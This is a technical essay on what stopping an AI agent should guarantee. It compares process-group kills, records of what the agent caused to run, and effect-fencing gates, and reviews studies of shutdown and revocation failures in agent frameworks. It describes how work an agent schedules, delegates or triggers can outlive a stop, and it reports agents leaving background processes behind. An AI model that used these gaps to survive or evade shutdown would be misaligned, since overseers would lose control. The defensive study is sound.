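A namespace or control group can include processes that don't descend from the agent. The manual notes that some processes in a namespace may have parents outside it. If an engineer starts a diagnostic program inside the agent's container from outside, the stop kills that program too. A container's namespace and control group also don't always contain the same processes. Brauner mentions containers that deliberately share their control group with outside processes that are meant to end when the container does. Killing the namespace's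 first process would miss these helpers, but cgroup.kill would reach them because it ignores namespaces.

#### Windows job objects

The Windows counterpart is a job object, a group of processes that the system manages as a unit. According to Microsoft's *Job Objects*, a process can never leave a job it has joined, and any children it creates in the ordinary way join the same job by default. Terminating the job ends every process currently associated with it, and none of them can postpone or handle the termination, according to Microsoft's reference page for the termination function. A job can also be set so that Windows terminates these processes when the last reference to the job closes. This happens even if the supervisor crashes, provided no other program holds a reference.

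A child can still fail to join its parent's job. Job settings can exempt all children, or only those whose creator asks for it. Jobs can contain other jobs, and Microsoft's *Nested Jobs* explains that an exempt child leaves its immediate job and each enclosing one up to the first that forbids exemptions. A supervisor's job that forbids exemptions therefore keeps the child even if an inner job allows them. Microsoft also notes that children created through a Windows management interface do not join. A system service creates these processes on the caller's behalf, much as the daemon does in the build example.

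A process can also end up outside its job if the supervisor crashes at the wrong moment. The traditional method is to create the process in a suspended state, assign it to the job, and then let it run. A crash before the assignment leaves the suspended process outside the job. Microsoft's *A more direct and mistake-free way of creating a process* (2023) says that customers had reported many abandoned suspended processes on their servers, and gives such crashes as the suspected cause. Since Windows 10, a program can name the job when it creates the process, and Windows then assigns the process before any of its code runs.

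A job can send the supervisor messages about events such as the end of a process, but Microsoft does not guarantee the delivery of most of them. A supervisor that reports only after receiving such a message may wait forever if the message is lost. In that case, stopped ⇝ reported would be false even though D would still be true.

### The narrow scope in the build example

The table shows which definitions include each part of the build, assuming the supervisor put the agent into its own group before the agent started anything and nothing has left the group since.

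| | Chain of parents | Descent (chain of creators) | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script | yes | yes | yes |
| The helper, while the script runs | yes | yes | yes |
| The helper, after the script has exited | no | yes | yes |
| The job, once the daemon has started it | no | no | no |

All three definitions exclude the job because the daemon is its parent and creator, and the job inherits the daemon's group. While the job is still in the queue, it has no process for the kernel to list.

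If the agent had started its own scheduler, the daemon and the job would both be in scope. The job would do the same work either way, but whether it is in scope depends on who started the scheduler, which the person pressing stop may not know.

In the first table of the running example, the system accepts the stop in state 3. Under the narrow definitions, and excluding the agent itself, Live is {script, helper} in that state, {helper} in state 4, and ∅ from state 5 onwards. A, B and C are therefore true. D is also true if the system reports success in state 5 and leaves the message on the screen. The daemon starts the job in state 6 and the job runs to completion, but no formula becomes false.

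### Why defend a guarantee with this gap

Defenders of the narrow scope reply that a guarantee that holds is worth more than a wider one that nobody can check. A supervisor can confirm that a control group is empty by reading its `populated` field. To confirm that nothing the agent caused is still running, it would need to know why every service on the machine, and perhaps on other machines, started each of its processes. The wider guarantee may therefore rest only on the hope that the list of services was complete.

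The demand for a reliable guarantee also led engineers to improve the mechanisms. In *Killing processes that don't want to die*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, wahern (2018) argued that reading a control group's list of processes and then killing them was faster than using any other list, but no different in principle. He wanted a way to manage processes "reliably, consistently, and *provably*". Another commenter, Cyberax, replied that killing by control group was already too fast for a process to escape in normal conditions. Cyberax may have been right about ordinary programs, but a guarantee about every behaviour must also cover the rare run in which a process escapes. Linux later added cgroup.kill, which does not depend on the supervisor winning a race.

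The narrow property can be checked by reading `populated`, which is straightforward, but a few successful readings are weak evidence about every possible run. The Linux kernel includes an automatic test of `cgroup.kill` with three cases: a hundred processes in one group, five processes spread over a tree of ten groups, and a small "fork bomb", a program that multiplies itself. Each case waits up to ten seconds for the kernel's notification and then checks that `populated` is 0. But the fork bomb forks only twice, producing four processes, and the test waits a tenth of a second before the kill. By then the forking is almost certainly over, so this case hardly tests what happens when a fork and a kill coincide.

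The larger problem is that a true statement about the narrow scope can mislead readers. In state 5, "No process in the agent's group is running" is accurate, but a reader could wrongly conclude that everything has stopped, including the scheduled job. An honest termination report would have to state its scope, and even then the reader would need to know what the agent can do through processes outside that scope.

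The gap can also grow without anyone changing the specification. Suppose engineers speed up the build by moving the helper's work to a permanent compilation service. The formulas stay true and the tests still pass, even though the specification no longer covers compilation.

Defenders of the narrow view can respond by restricting the agent. If it cannot contact the scheduler or any other service that runs programs on request, its group contains every process it can cause to run, and the narrow guarantee covers the same processes as the wide one. This is probably the best form of the narrow view, and it may be practical for an agent that only needs to compile files. An agent whose work depends on such services would lose much of its usefulness. The restriction also brings back part of the original difficulty, because an engineer can show that it is complete only by identifying every service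 that would start a process at the agent's request.

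## The view that counts everything the agent caused to run

On the wide view, the guarantee covers everything the agent caused to run, through whatever service. Someone who presses stop usually wants the agent's work to end and doesn't care which program called fork. If the guarantee leaves out a job the agent scheduled because the scheduler's daemon forked it, the meaning of the stop command depends on a detail of the scheduler's design.

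Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, applies this view to tests in which an AI agent may behave dangerously. Lu's "coordinated shutdown" covers work the agent has delegated to another agent, actions it has scheduled, and independently running programs it has launched. A shutdown controller finds this work in protected records of what each agent started or delegated. It cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules, and revokes permissions. A separate verifier then checks for anything left. The article proposes this design but does not test it, so it is better evidence that such a shutdown is needed than that one can be built.

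*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that the coding agents Claude and Gemini leave background processes behind. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) treats work that survives cancellation as a forty-year-old problem, in which one machine keeps computing a result for a caller on another machine after that caller has gone away.

### A record of causes

To define the scope, the model needs a history variable, cause, which gives the origin of each process or pending job. Let queue be the set of jobs waiting in the scheduler. Two new actions describe how a job enters the queue and how the daemon starts it:

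```
Submit(p, j) ≜ ∧ p ∈ alive
               ∧ j ∈ fresh
               ∧ queue' = queue ∪ {j}
               ∧ fresh' = fresh \ {j}
               ∧ cause' = [cause EXCEPT ![j] = p]
               ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨alive, parent, creator, stopped⟩

Start(j, c)  ≜ ∧ daemon ∈ alive
               ∧ j ∈ queue
               ∧ c ∈ fresh
               ∧ queue'   = queue \ {j}
               ∧ alive'   = alive ∪ {c}
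               ∧ fresh'   = fresh \ {c}
               ∧ parent'  = [parent  EXCEPT ![c] = daemon]
               ∧ creator' = [creator EXCEPT ![c] = daemon]
               ∧ cause'   = [cause   EXCEPT ![c] = j]
               ∧ UNCHANGED stopped
```

The Fork action from the previous section also needs a line that sets cause[c] to p, so that an ordinary child has its creator as its cause. Creator and cause differ only in Start, where the new process c has the daemon as its creator and the job j as its cause. The scope is then:

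```
Caused(x) ≜ ∃n ≥ 1 : causeⁿ(x) = agent
Live      ≜ {x ∈ alive ∪ queue : Caused(x)}
```

The daemon is not in scope, because it was running before the agent existed and its chain of causes leads back to the first process on the system. The process it starts for the agent is in scope, because that chain runs from c to j to the agent. If the same daemon runs a job for another customer, that job's chain leads to that customer, so stopping the agent does not terminate it.

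Live now contains pending jobs as well as processes. A pending job leaves Live when the supervisor cancels it, or when the daemon starts it and the new process replaces it. The table compares the two scopes from the stop onward.

| State | What has just happened | Live by descent | Live by cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The system accepts the stop command | {script, helper} | {script, helper, j} |
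| 4 | The supervisor kills the script | {helper} | {helper, j} |
| 5 | The supervisor kills the helper | ∅ | {j} |
| 6 | The daemon starts the job | ∅ | {c} |
| 7 | The job finishes | ∅ | ∅ |

Because Live includes j, a report of success in state 5 would be false, and the system has to wait until state 7.

The wider scope doesn't by itself prevent the job from running. B and C are still true of this run, because the job finishes and nothing follows it. Only D changes, and only if the system reports too early. An author who wants the job never to start has to add a safety property:

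```
□[stopped ⇒ Live' ⊆ Live]_vars
```

This means that nothing new joins Live after the stop, a condition the daemon violates in state 6. This condition extends the earlier ban on spawning, which guaranteed B, to services. A repeating job makes B itself harder to satisfy because its entry stays in the queue after each run. If the supervisor kills the runs but leaves the entry, Live never becomes empty.

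Some services, such as the permanent compilation service from the previous section, do the requested work inside their own process without starting another. For these services, the model needs an item for each request in progress, so that a supervisor can cancel the agent's request without killing the service. *AgentEvolver* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a system for running agents, where a call to a component has its own identity and owner even though the system creates no new agent process for it.

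### Requests and other influences

"Caused" could also be read more loosely than "requested". The daemon reads the agent's message, so the agent has influenced the daemon too. If every influence counted, the daemon would be in scope from state 2, and so would every job it ran afterwards for anyone.

*Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a monitoring tool for the Linux kernel that counts influences of this kind. When an unrelated process reads data that the agent's processes have written, the tool links that process to the agent. It deliberately records too many links rather than too few. This suits an investigator tracing where the agent's data went, but a supervisor that terminated every linked process would close a colleague's text editor because it had opened a build log written by the agent's processes.

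Influence does matter when the reason for stopping is bad data. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Airlock*, using a smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a device schedule with a wrong entry, and the assistant then answered users and operated a lamp. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. When the schedule was blocked at its source at that point, 13 lamp commands based on the bad entry still went through per run, as many as with no intervention. Airlock traced which work had read the schedule and let none of these commands through, while an unrelated automation agent completed all 10 of its commands. A record of requests would have missed the lamp commands, because they were requested by users rather than the planner.

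Tracing influence also catches work that the bad data did not change. In a trial by Zhan and colleagues with three coding agents, three messages based on an out-of-date document led the system to mark 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as contaminated. The system tracks what an agent has read but not whether the agent used it. For an ordinary stop command, tracing requests seems the better default. Lu allows for this, writing only that work others have started from the agent's saved information "may" need to stop too.

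Another of Lu's cases doesn't fit a simple record of requests. A program may start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so killing the agent starts the task. If the agent set up this trigger, the trigger is a pending item with the agent as its cause, and the definition covers it. But if an administrator set it up, its chain of causes leads to the administrator, so the definition leaves it out even though stopping the agent sets it off. Lu requires the controller to disable the triggered task regardless of who arranged it. The simplest fix is to record the agent as the cause of anything set to start when its signal stops.

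Let Armed be the set of such triggers that are still active. The supervisor should kill the agent only when Armed = ∅, and an author can add this as a condition on the kill action. Lu adds that if the agent provides a service that must continue, a trusted replacement must take over first. Requiring Armed = ∅ means that the supervisor can never kill the agent if it cannot reach the program that holds the trigger, a problem the article does not discuss. If the agent is doing damage, it may be better to kill it at once and deal with the triggered task afterwards.

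### Work that serves two principals

One objection to the wide view is that stopping everything downstream of the agent can stop other people's work. A worker may serve two principals (people or agents with the right to give it tasks). If one principal stops, the worker should continue the other's tasks.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, study a version of this problem that concerns authority. They draw a graph G with an arrow from p to c when agent p has delegated authority to agent c. Some nodes are roots, whose authority everyone accepts from the start. Let reach(G) be the set of nodes to which a path of arrows leads from some root. When someone withdraws a set R of arrows, the agents that should lose their authority are:

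```
T(R, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)
```

These are the agents that had a path from a root before the withdrawal and have none after it. When a single arrow is withdrawn, they are exactly the agents that were reachable from a root only through that arrow. A program can compute the set with two searches of the graph. The more common method, a tree cascade, removes the agent at the end of the withdrawn arrow and everything below it.

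Suppose a root delegates to a build agent A and a release agent B. Both delegate to a compiler agent C, which delegates to a file-copying agent D. The table shows which of the four agents each method removes.

| Withdrawn | Tree cascade | Agents with no path left |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | C, D | none |
| root → A | A, C, D | A |
| root → B | B, C, D | B |
| root → A and root → B | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

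Stopping the build agent corresponds to the second row. The cascade also removes C and D, which the release agent still needs. A supervisor that handles stops one at a time can get the last row wrong. If it works out each withdrawal separately on the original graph and combines the results, it removes only A and B, because each calculation still includes the other path to C. Liu and colleagues tested this method on nearly 40,000 sets of arrows in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of them.

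Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In 13 of them, an agent had more than one parent. In all 320 withdrawals where the agent had another parent, the cascade removed the agent and their rule kept it. This result follows from the two definitions, so the count of 13 in 25 is more informative. Because they chose the workflows, the count shows that sharing occurs but not how often.

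However, an agent can cause a task to run without supplying the authority for it. Suppose A asks B for a favour, and B uses its own authority to give C a task. The path from the root through B to C survives when A stops, so under the VERA rule nothing changes for C. But A's request led to the task, so the person who stopped A would probably want the task stopped too. B can submit it again if it has its own reasons to.

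Distinguishing a daemon from its jobs is enough to handle most cases of sharing. C is like the daemon, so it stays out of scope, and the supervisor cancels only the requests that came from A. A single piece of work with two requesters is harder. If A and B ask for the same file and C compiles it once, cause has to give a set of requesters, and the author must say what happens when one of them stops.

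Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, handle this by recording each minimal set of principals whose authority is enough for the work. The record for the shared compilation is {{A}, {B}}, since either principal is enough. The record for a release that needs approval from both is {{A, B}}. When A stops, the release must end. The compilation may continue, but only after the system explicitly switches it from A's authority to B's without changing the operation. Without that switch, work could go on under A's authority just because B also uses the worker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the VERA rule covers only the case in which either principal is enough.

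### Gaps in the record

The more serious objection is that the supervisor may not know what the agent caused. In the model, cause is always correct because every action that starts work also updates it. But the supervisor cannot consult a history variable, so a real supervisor needs a record of its own. Let Found be the set of unfinished work that the supervisor attributes to the agent on the basis of that record. The supervisor can make sure that it reports success only when Found is empty. To get from there to D, one needs another assumption:

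```
□(Live ⊆ Found) ∧ □(reported ⇒ Found = ∅)  ⇒  □(reported ⇒ Live = ∅)
```

The first conjunct is that the record is complete, and nothing else in the specification implies it. B also depends on it, just as killing from a list of processes depended on Live ⊆ list. If the agent writes an entry directly into a schedule file instead of using the scheduler's normal interface, the record contains no submission for that job, and the supervisor misses the job and every process it later forks.

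Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that a trace may contain every call and still not show which ones happened under a particular delegation. So in the build example, the daemon would have to attach j's identity to the process it starts. If the log shows only that the daemon forked something at ten past nine, the supervisor has to guess whether j caused it.

Zhu and Wang explicitly assume in their proofs that a list, fixed at the moment of the stop, is complete, covering every system and every channel through which the agent's authority could pass work on. Things that can carry work forward include timers, scheduled tasks, delegated credentials and webhooks, which are standing requests for one service to call another when something happens. If evidence is missing, their system returns "indeterminate" and never treats a timeout as success. In the terms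 used here, reported then stays false. D is safe, but stopped ⇝ reported fails if the evidence never arrives.

The record also has to be up to date. Airlock relies on sending every dispatch, message and device command through its own software, which removes most ways around the record. When Zhan and colleagues overloaded it with 63 agents, entries reached the central controller tens of seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs was free of faulty actions after the alert. The controller never wrongly reported that containment was complete, but it could not stop actions whose entries had not yet reached it.

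A supervisor can guard against gaps in its records by making Found larger than necessary. The implication above still holds, because it requires only that Found contain Live. But the extra items are other people's work, and Lu accepts that a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks when records are incomplete. Sparing the shared work therefore gets harder as the record gets less complete.

An agent may know about a task but be unable to end it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a client request cancellation, but the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work", as Zhan and colleagues note in a comparison of such controls. So when a task runs on someone else's service, fairness of the cancel action is an assumption about that service.

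### Runtimes that give every agent an owner

Engineers can avoid many of these gaps if one program, the runtime, starts every agent and records its owner. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime of this kind written in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove theorems about their code. The runtime's ledger lists every agent and its parent. Retiring an agent deletes its working directory and permissions, so nothing can run as that agent again. It also retires all the agent's descendants, deepest first. This order works only if no agent higher up can create a replacement in the meantime. Otherwise, the race between listing and killing recurs.

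L3M also has a daemon that wakes sleeping agents when a timer expires or a message arrives. The daemon serves all of a user's agents on a machine and keeps running when one of them retires. Each timer belongs to one agent, and a retired agent has no permissions left, so it cannot run. In the build example, the daemon would survive, but if the job was an L3M agent below the one that stopped, the job would not start.

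Other runtimes assign ownership differently. *AgentEvolver* routes every ending through a "stopping" state and keeps the ownership record until cleanup finishes, but stopping depends on the agent's cooperation while its loop is running. In *Quine* (2026), each agent is an ordinary operating-system process owned by its parent process. This is simple, but a supervisor that relies only on parent links has the orphan problem described earlier.

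A worker's owner is also not always the agent that caused it to run. By default, an L3M agent may send messages to its ancestors. If it asks its parent to start a second worker, that worker becomes the agent's sibling and keeps running after the agent is retired. The ledger correctly records the worker's owner but does not record which agent asked for it.

Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their confinement argument does not cover an agent with permission to use an unrestricted shell. They assume that the separate service that runs containers enforces the plan it receives, and they argue, but do not prove, that their individual checks are secure in combination. Their main theorems concern permissions, budgets, review and undoing edits, and none states that every process has ended after an agent retires.

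The ledger also covers only processes inside the system. An L3M agent may have permission to push code to a remote repository, and many repositories start a build automatically when new code arrives. By pushing code, the agent then causes a process to run on a machine where the runtime can't detect or kill it.

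## The view that requires no further effect

When a push to a remote repository starts a build on someone else's machine, the supervisor cannot kill the build but may be able to make it harmless. If the build finishes by uploading a package to the company's release server, the server can refuse the upload. On the third view, a stop command should guarantee that refusal, because the person who pressed stop cares about emails, payments and uploads, and a process matters only because it can produce these effects.

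Terminating every process is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent further effects. By state 5 of the build example, the script and the helper are dead, but the scheduler still has a job to run. A remote service may also use a credential that the agent gave it, such as an access token, even when none of the agent's processes is left anywhere. Conversely, if the helper runs for an hour after the stop but every service it contacts refuses its requests, it uses some electricity but changes nothing outside itself.

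Let r be the stopped run, meaning all the work done for the agent's task, and let accepted be the set of effects that services have accepted so far. For each effect e, run[e] is the run that e belongs to. A fence is a check at the point of effect that rejects anything belonging to r, and fenced is true while the fence is in place.

```
□[fenced ⇒ ∀e ∈ accepted' \ accepted : run[e] ≠ r]_vars
```

This safety property means that no step adds an effect of r while the fence is in place. A system that never installs a fence satisfies it, so a specification also needs stopped ⇝ fenced.

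Live does not appear in either formula. Suppose each process in the relay tries to send an email, and the mail server has a fence from the moment of the stop. Both formulas are then true, although Live is never empty and B is false. Conversely, if the supervisor kills the script and the helper but nobody installs a fence, B is true under the narrow scope, but the scheduled job can still upload its package.

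The two formulas allow effects between the stop and the fence. A stricter version replaces `fenced` with `stopped`, but it can be relied on only if accepting the stop and installing the fence are a single step.

The strongest argument for this view is that refusing is easier than finding. A supervisor that kills has to find every process in scope. A gate that refuses can wait for requests to arrive, and only has to recognise which run each one belongs to. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a monitor that works this way. Each agent holds a capability, an unforgeable token that records what its holder may do and which capability it came from. Before any action that moves data, the monitor checks that nobody has revoked the capability or any of its ancestors:

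```
Active(c) ≜ ∀n ≥ 0 : ¬revoked(parentⁿ(c))
```

Here n runs over the ancestors that exist, starting with c itself. The formula resembles Descends, but a supervisor must evaluate Descends for every process on the machine, whereas the monitor evaluates Active only for an agent that tries to act. Tran-Truong and colleagues justify the check on practical grounds, noting that many frameworks queue work, so a worker may wake after someone has cancelled its task. The monitor doesn't prevent the worker from waking, but it denies the worker's action.

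### What six agent frameworks do when a caller cancels

*Stop Means Stop*, by Sajjad Khan, examines the stop controls in LangGraph and five other agent frameworks. Khan states in four clauses what users expect of these controls. The first three concern approval, rejection and resuming. The fourth, B4 (unrelated to formula B), covers cancellation and timeouts. It requires that no further effect of the run land after the caller observes the stop. Khan judges each clause at the commit point, the moment after which a tool can no longer take back its action by itself. For an email, this is the hand-off for delivery. Computation before that point does not count.

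Khan tested the clauses with small programs called probes. Each sets up a minimal workflow in a real framework, without a language model, and represents an effect by adding an entry to a log. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation. In the cancellation probe, the caller cancels the run while a tool is working, and the framework violates B4 if the log entry appears after the caller sees the cancellation. The timeout probe does the same with a deadline.

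| Framework and version | Cancel, tool on a worker thread | Cancel, purely asynchronous tool | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | effect lands | no effect | effect lands |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | effect lands | no result given | no effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | effect lands | no effect | effect lands |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | effect lands | no effect | no effect; rejects timeouts on synchronous tools |
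| CrewAI 1.15.1 | effect lands | no result given | effect lands, and the caller learns of the timeout only then |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | not applicable | effect lands | effect lands |

An asynchronous tool runs on an event loop, a scheduler inside the program that switches between tasks when one has to wait. Python can cancel the tool during such a wait, before it has its effect. A tool in a worker thread runs independently of the loop, and cancelling the run only makes the caller stop waiting for it. In Node, which runs LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code continues after a cancellation, because a program cannot interrupt a promise, JavaScript's object for a pending result. Whether "cancel" works can therefore depend on how the tool is written, which the user cannot see.

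A worker thread belongs to the framework's own process, so killing that process would have ended the thread. The table is therefore evidence against relying on a framework's cancel function, not against `cgroup.kill`. But one process may host many runs, and killing that process would end all of them.

Khan also ran the probes on Temporal, a system that records each step of a workflow so that it can resume after a crash. Temporal delivers a cancellation only when the step sends a heartbeat, a periodic signal that it is still running. A step that sent no heartbeats committed its effect after the caller had observed the cancellation, while the same step with heartbeats received the cancellation and did nothing more. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, so Khan doesn't count it as a broken guarantee.

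A pause for approval can fail in a similar way. In all five frameworks that can ask for human approval before a tool runs, another tool called in parallel acted while the run was waiting for the answer.

Probes can show that a failure is possible but can't measure how often it happens. Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found two direct reports of failed cancellation, one from a LangGraph user and one from a LlamaIndex user. In the LlamaIndex report, a workflow handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. Khan treats these reports as a lower bound, since operators can't report late effects they never learn about.

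### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that a tool must ask before it acts. A wrapper around the tool, 22 lines long in Python, sends the gate three items: the run, a key that names the effect (such as the refund for a certain order), and whether a human must approve it. The gate then makes these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
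2. If it has already released an effect with the same run and key, it refuses the new request as a duplicate.
3. If a human has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it records the effect as released and tells the tool to go ahead.

When someone cancels a run, the gate adds it to the set of cancelled runs and drops any effects it was holding for that run. An approval that arrives later changes nothing. Khan calls this rule fence-on-cancel.

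Suppose a worker thread survives the cancellation, finishes composing an email and tries to send it. The request fails at the first check, and the wrapper returns an ordinary result indicating that the tool did not act. Khan tried this with surviving tools in all six frameworks, five times each, and none of the late effects happened. In CrewAI the caller still had to wait past its deadline, because the gate controls effects but not the framework's timing.

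The gate handles one request at a time, so every submission comes either before or after the cancellation. Accepting the stop and installing the fence are a single step, so the strict formula is true if "accepted" means "released by the gate".

It is not always true of the effects themselves. Suppose a thread receives its release, and the operating system then suspends it for a minute. If someone presses stop during that minute, the gate fences the run, but the thread already has its release, so it still sends its email when it resumes. Khan acknowledges that the gate cannot recall a released effect that is in flight at an outside service. The same limit seems to apply to an effect that has not yet left the tool, although B4, judged at the commit point, would count it as a violation. To close this interval, the service that performs the effect would have to check the fence in the same step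 that commits the effect.

Khan's four clauses are all safety properties, and a gate that refused every request would satisfy them. To check that SoundGate lets legitimate work through, Khan ran 20 customer-service episodes from a public benchmark, with immediate approval of every change. The gate released all 20 changes the agent made, with a median overhead of 1.1 milliseconds each. The wrapper refuses requests when it can't reach the gate, so a gate crash halts the effects of every run that depends on it. In its durable mode, the gate writes each cancellation to disk before acknowledging it, and in a test the fences survived a sudden kill and restart.

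### Complete mediation

B4 follows from the gate's rules only under complete mediation, the assumption that every effect passes through the gate. A tool that the operator forgot to put behind the gate can still act after the stop. Complete mediation has the same role that Live ⊆ Found had for the record of causes, but the operator has to list the places where effects happen instead of the pieces of work that might cause them. This list may be easier to complete, since there is only one release server no matter how many helpers the agent starts.

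The simplest way to meet the assumption is to wrap every tool, which relies on developers remembering to do so. Khan also wrote a program that searches the code for unwrapped calls, but it misses calls chosen at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. If a developer overlooks a tool, no warning appears, and the tool's effects continue after the stop.

The kernel can enforce the assumption more reliably. One method runs the tool in a network namespace, an isolated view of the network, from which it can reach only the gate. Another attaches small programs to the tool's control group, and these make the kernel refuse connections to any other address. A tool that someone forgot to wrap then fails with a network error the first time anyone uses it. Khan repeated the trials with all five Python frameworks inside such a namespace, and the kernel refused the unwrapped tool's connection each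 time.

These two methods cover only the network. A tool can also act by writing a file that another program reads, by contacting a local service, or through memory shared with another process. These channels matter more than the network in the build example, because the helper's main effect is to write files and the agent may submit its job to the scheduler through a local connection. Khan tested a filter on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. An unwrapped tool escaped through all three channels without the filter and through none with it. Because the filter blocks all file writing, a compiler would need a finer rule that allows writing in one directory. Khan demonstrated such a rule using Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting file access. But if another program acts on files in that directory, the tool can still have effects through that program.

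All these mechanisms are specific to Linux, and they restrict only processes that the operator can put inside them. A build on a remote machine has to be restricted at the services it uses.

### What Khan proved and what Khan tested

Khan verified the gate's decision rules with three tools for mathematical checking. The table adds a fourth, Loom, which runs the real code.

| Tool | Object checked | Result |
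|---|---|---|
| Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust | a model of the rules handling one request after another | 11 items verified |
| TLC | a TLA+ model in which requests arrive in any order | no violation in up to 74,805,201 distinct states, with four runs and three keys or the reverse |
| TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+ | the same TLA+ model, with any number of runs and keys | all 68 proof obligations discharged |
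| Loom, which tries every order in which threads can take turns | the gate's actual Rust code in three small scenarios | no failure |

The first three results are about models. Khan connects them to the program by testing, which is weaker than a proof. One test gave the model and the code the same 12 million random operations and found no difference. Another tried all 20 possible operations in each of the 729 states of a small version, also without finding a difference.

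The work uncovered two real defects. Randomised testing found that an early version could release one effect twice if a tool resubmitted it without asking for approval. Model checking found that a late rejection could mark an already released effect as rejected. Khan also put five deliberate faults into the code to check whether the tests would detect them. Comparing the code with the model caught four. The fifth weakened the fence when an approval and a cancellation arrived at the same moment, and only Loom detected it. A fence can therefore pass every test that sends one request at a time and still fail in a race.

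None of these checks covers complete mediation or the interval between a release and the tool's action, because the models include the gate's responses but not what a tool does afterwards.

### One stop, several services

The places that accept effects are called sinks. If every effect passes through one gate, the stop and the fence can be the same step. An agent that uses a mail provider, a code host and a payment service can produce effects in three sinks run by different companies, and no single step can fence them all.

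Zhu and Wang start with an execution that shows every usual sign of a successful stop. An agent places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The controller then cancels the task and receives a success response, revokes the agent's token, and observes that the local process has exited. All three observations are correct, but not everything has stopped, because the queue had already accepted the message. A remote worker picks it up and turns the reservation into a real effect.

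They instead propose root-scoped quiescence. A root is a source of authority, such as one user's permission for a task, and its epoch is a number that increases at each stop. The property concerns effects that use one root's retired epoch. Work under other roots may continue, including the shared work described in the previous section.

A stop begins with a single durable step called a cut, in which a central ledger retires the current epoch, moves to the next number, and freezes two lists. One contains every service, sink and message channel that the old work can reach, and the other contains every message in transit between them. From then on, nobody can issue, delegate or enlarge authority under the old epoch.

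The cut does not stop effects by itself, because work that already holds authority can still reach a sink. So each sink must confirm that the cut is genuine and then install its own fence. With old as the retired authority and auth[e] as the set of authorities that effect e uses, the safety requirement becomes:

```
∀s ∈ Sinks : □[fenced[s] ⇒ ∀e ∈ accepted'[s] \ accepted[s] : old ∉ auth[e]]_vars
```

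Each sink puts its fence and its accepted effects in a single local order. It refuses any old-epoch effect that comes after the fence. It must issue a receipt showing that an old-epoch effect preceded the fence if it accepted the effect between the cut and the fence, or if it accepted the effect before the cut but had not finished accounting for it by then. No one has to compare clocks or log positions between companies. However, a sink may accept an old-epoch effect an hour after the cut if its fence takes longer than an hour to arrive, and the safety requirement does not limit this delay.

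Zhu and Wang tested whether the fence prevented the effect. In each trial, a worker scheduled an effect before anyone intervened, acknowledged the cancellation, and then attempted the effect anyway. The sink accepted the effect in both trials with cancellation alone and in the one trial with a cut but no fence. It rejected the effect in both trials with a cut and a fence. It also rejected the effect after a restart and when the attempt came from a process that had read the ledger before the cut. Since the scheduled work was the same, the difference must come from the fence.

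#### A delivered stop is not yet a fence

A service may acknowledge and record a stop request without enforcing it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, measured the consequences on 16 cloud machines. When someone revoked an agent's authority, two receivers stored the notice, and each was supposed to forward it to four gateways that controlled the agent's tools. When a network rule blocked one receiver from reaching its gateways, that receiver still reported success. Its gateways were assigned 112 of the 225 calls and let all 112 through. With normal delivery, no effects got through.

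The assignment of calls to gateways fixed the number of calls at 112 in advance, so that number doesn't estimate how often this happens. The useful finding is that a successful delivery and a stored notice looked the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues also tried an agent that chose each call after seeing the result of the previous one. With the fault, the agent made 344 calls after the revocation and caused 145 effects. Without the fault, the gateways denied all 31 calls it made after the revocation.

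A revocation is declared complete only if every listed gateway has confirmed enforcement and no listed call has taken effect by the end of a fixed period. A finite log is enough to check this condition, but the condition does not cover unlisted gateways or later calls. The formulas with □ cover all later steps, so no log can confirm them. They need an argument about how the fence works.

#### Messages in transit

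Reports from separate services can also be misleading when combined. Service P may report that its outgoing queue is empty just before it sends a message, and service Q may report that its incoming queue is empty just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but old work is still moving between the services. Messages in transit cause the same problem in termination detection.

Zhu and Wang give each message that passes between services a unique identity. The sender records one sending event, and the record must later show exactly one final outcome: the receiver accepted the message into work that the system tracks, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Let T be the set of old-epoch messages that the cut froze, Sent the messages in the sending records, and Settled those with a final outcome. The system can certify the stop only if:

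```
Sent = T = Settled
```

The comparison uses identities, because equal totals could hide one lost message and one duplicate.

This accounting is useful even if every sink already refuses old-epoch effects, because the fences rely on every request carrying a correct record of its authority. If a message lost that record, the receiving worker might act on it under its own authority, and the fence would let the effect through. The accounting requires the receiver's record to include the authority that came with the message. It also shows that no old work is still waiting, which the fence formula does not require.

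### Three verdicts

A verifier combines the evidence from all the services and returns one of three verdicts. "Not quiescent" means it has found a specific problem, such as an open task or an old effect that a sink accepted after its fence. This verdict takes priority even if other evidence is missing. "Indeterminate" means the verifier has found no such problem but has missing or conflicting evidence. "Quiescent" requires complete evidence with nothing left open, and it is the only verdict that permits a report of success.

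Two verdicts, "stopped" and "not stopped", would not be enough, because an unreachable service would have to count as one or the other. Counting it as stopped could make the report false, and counting it as not stopped would send engineers looking for a task that might not exist.

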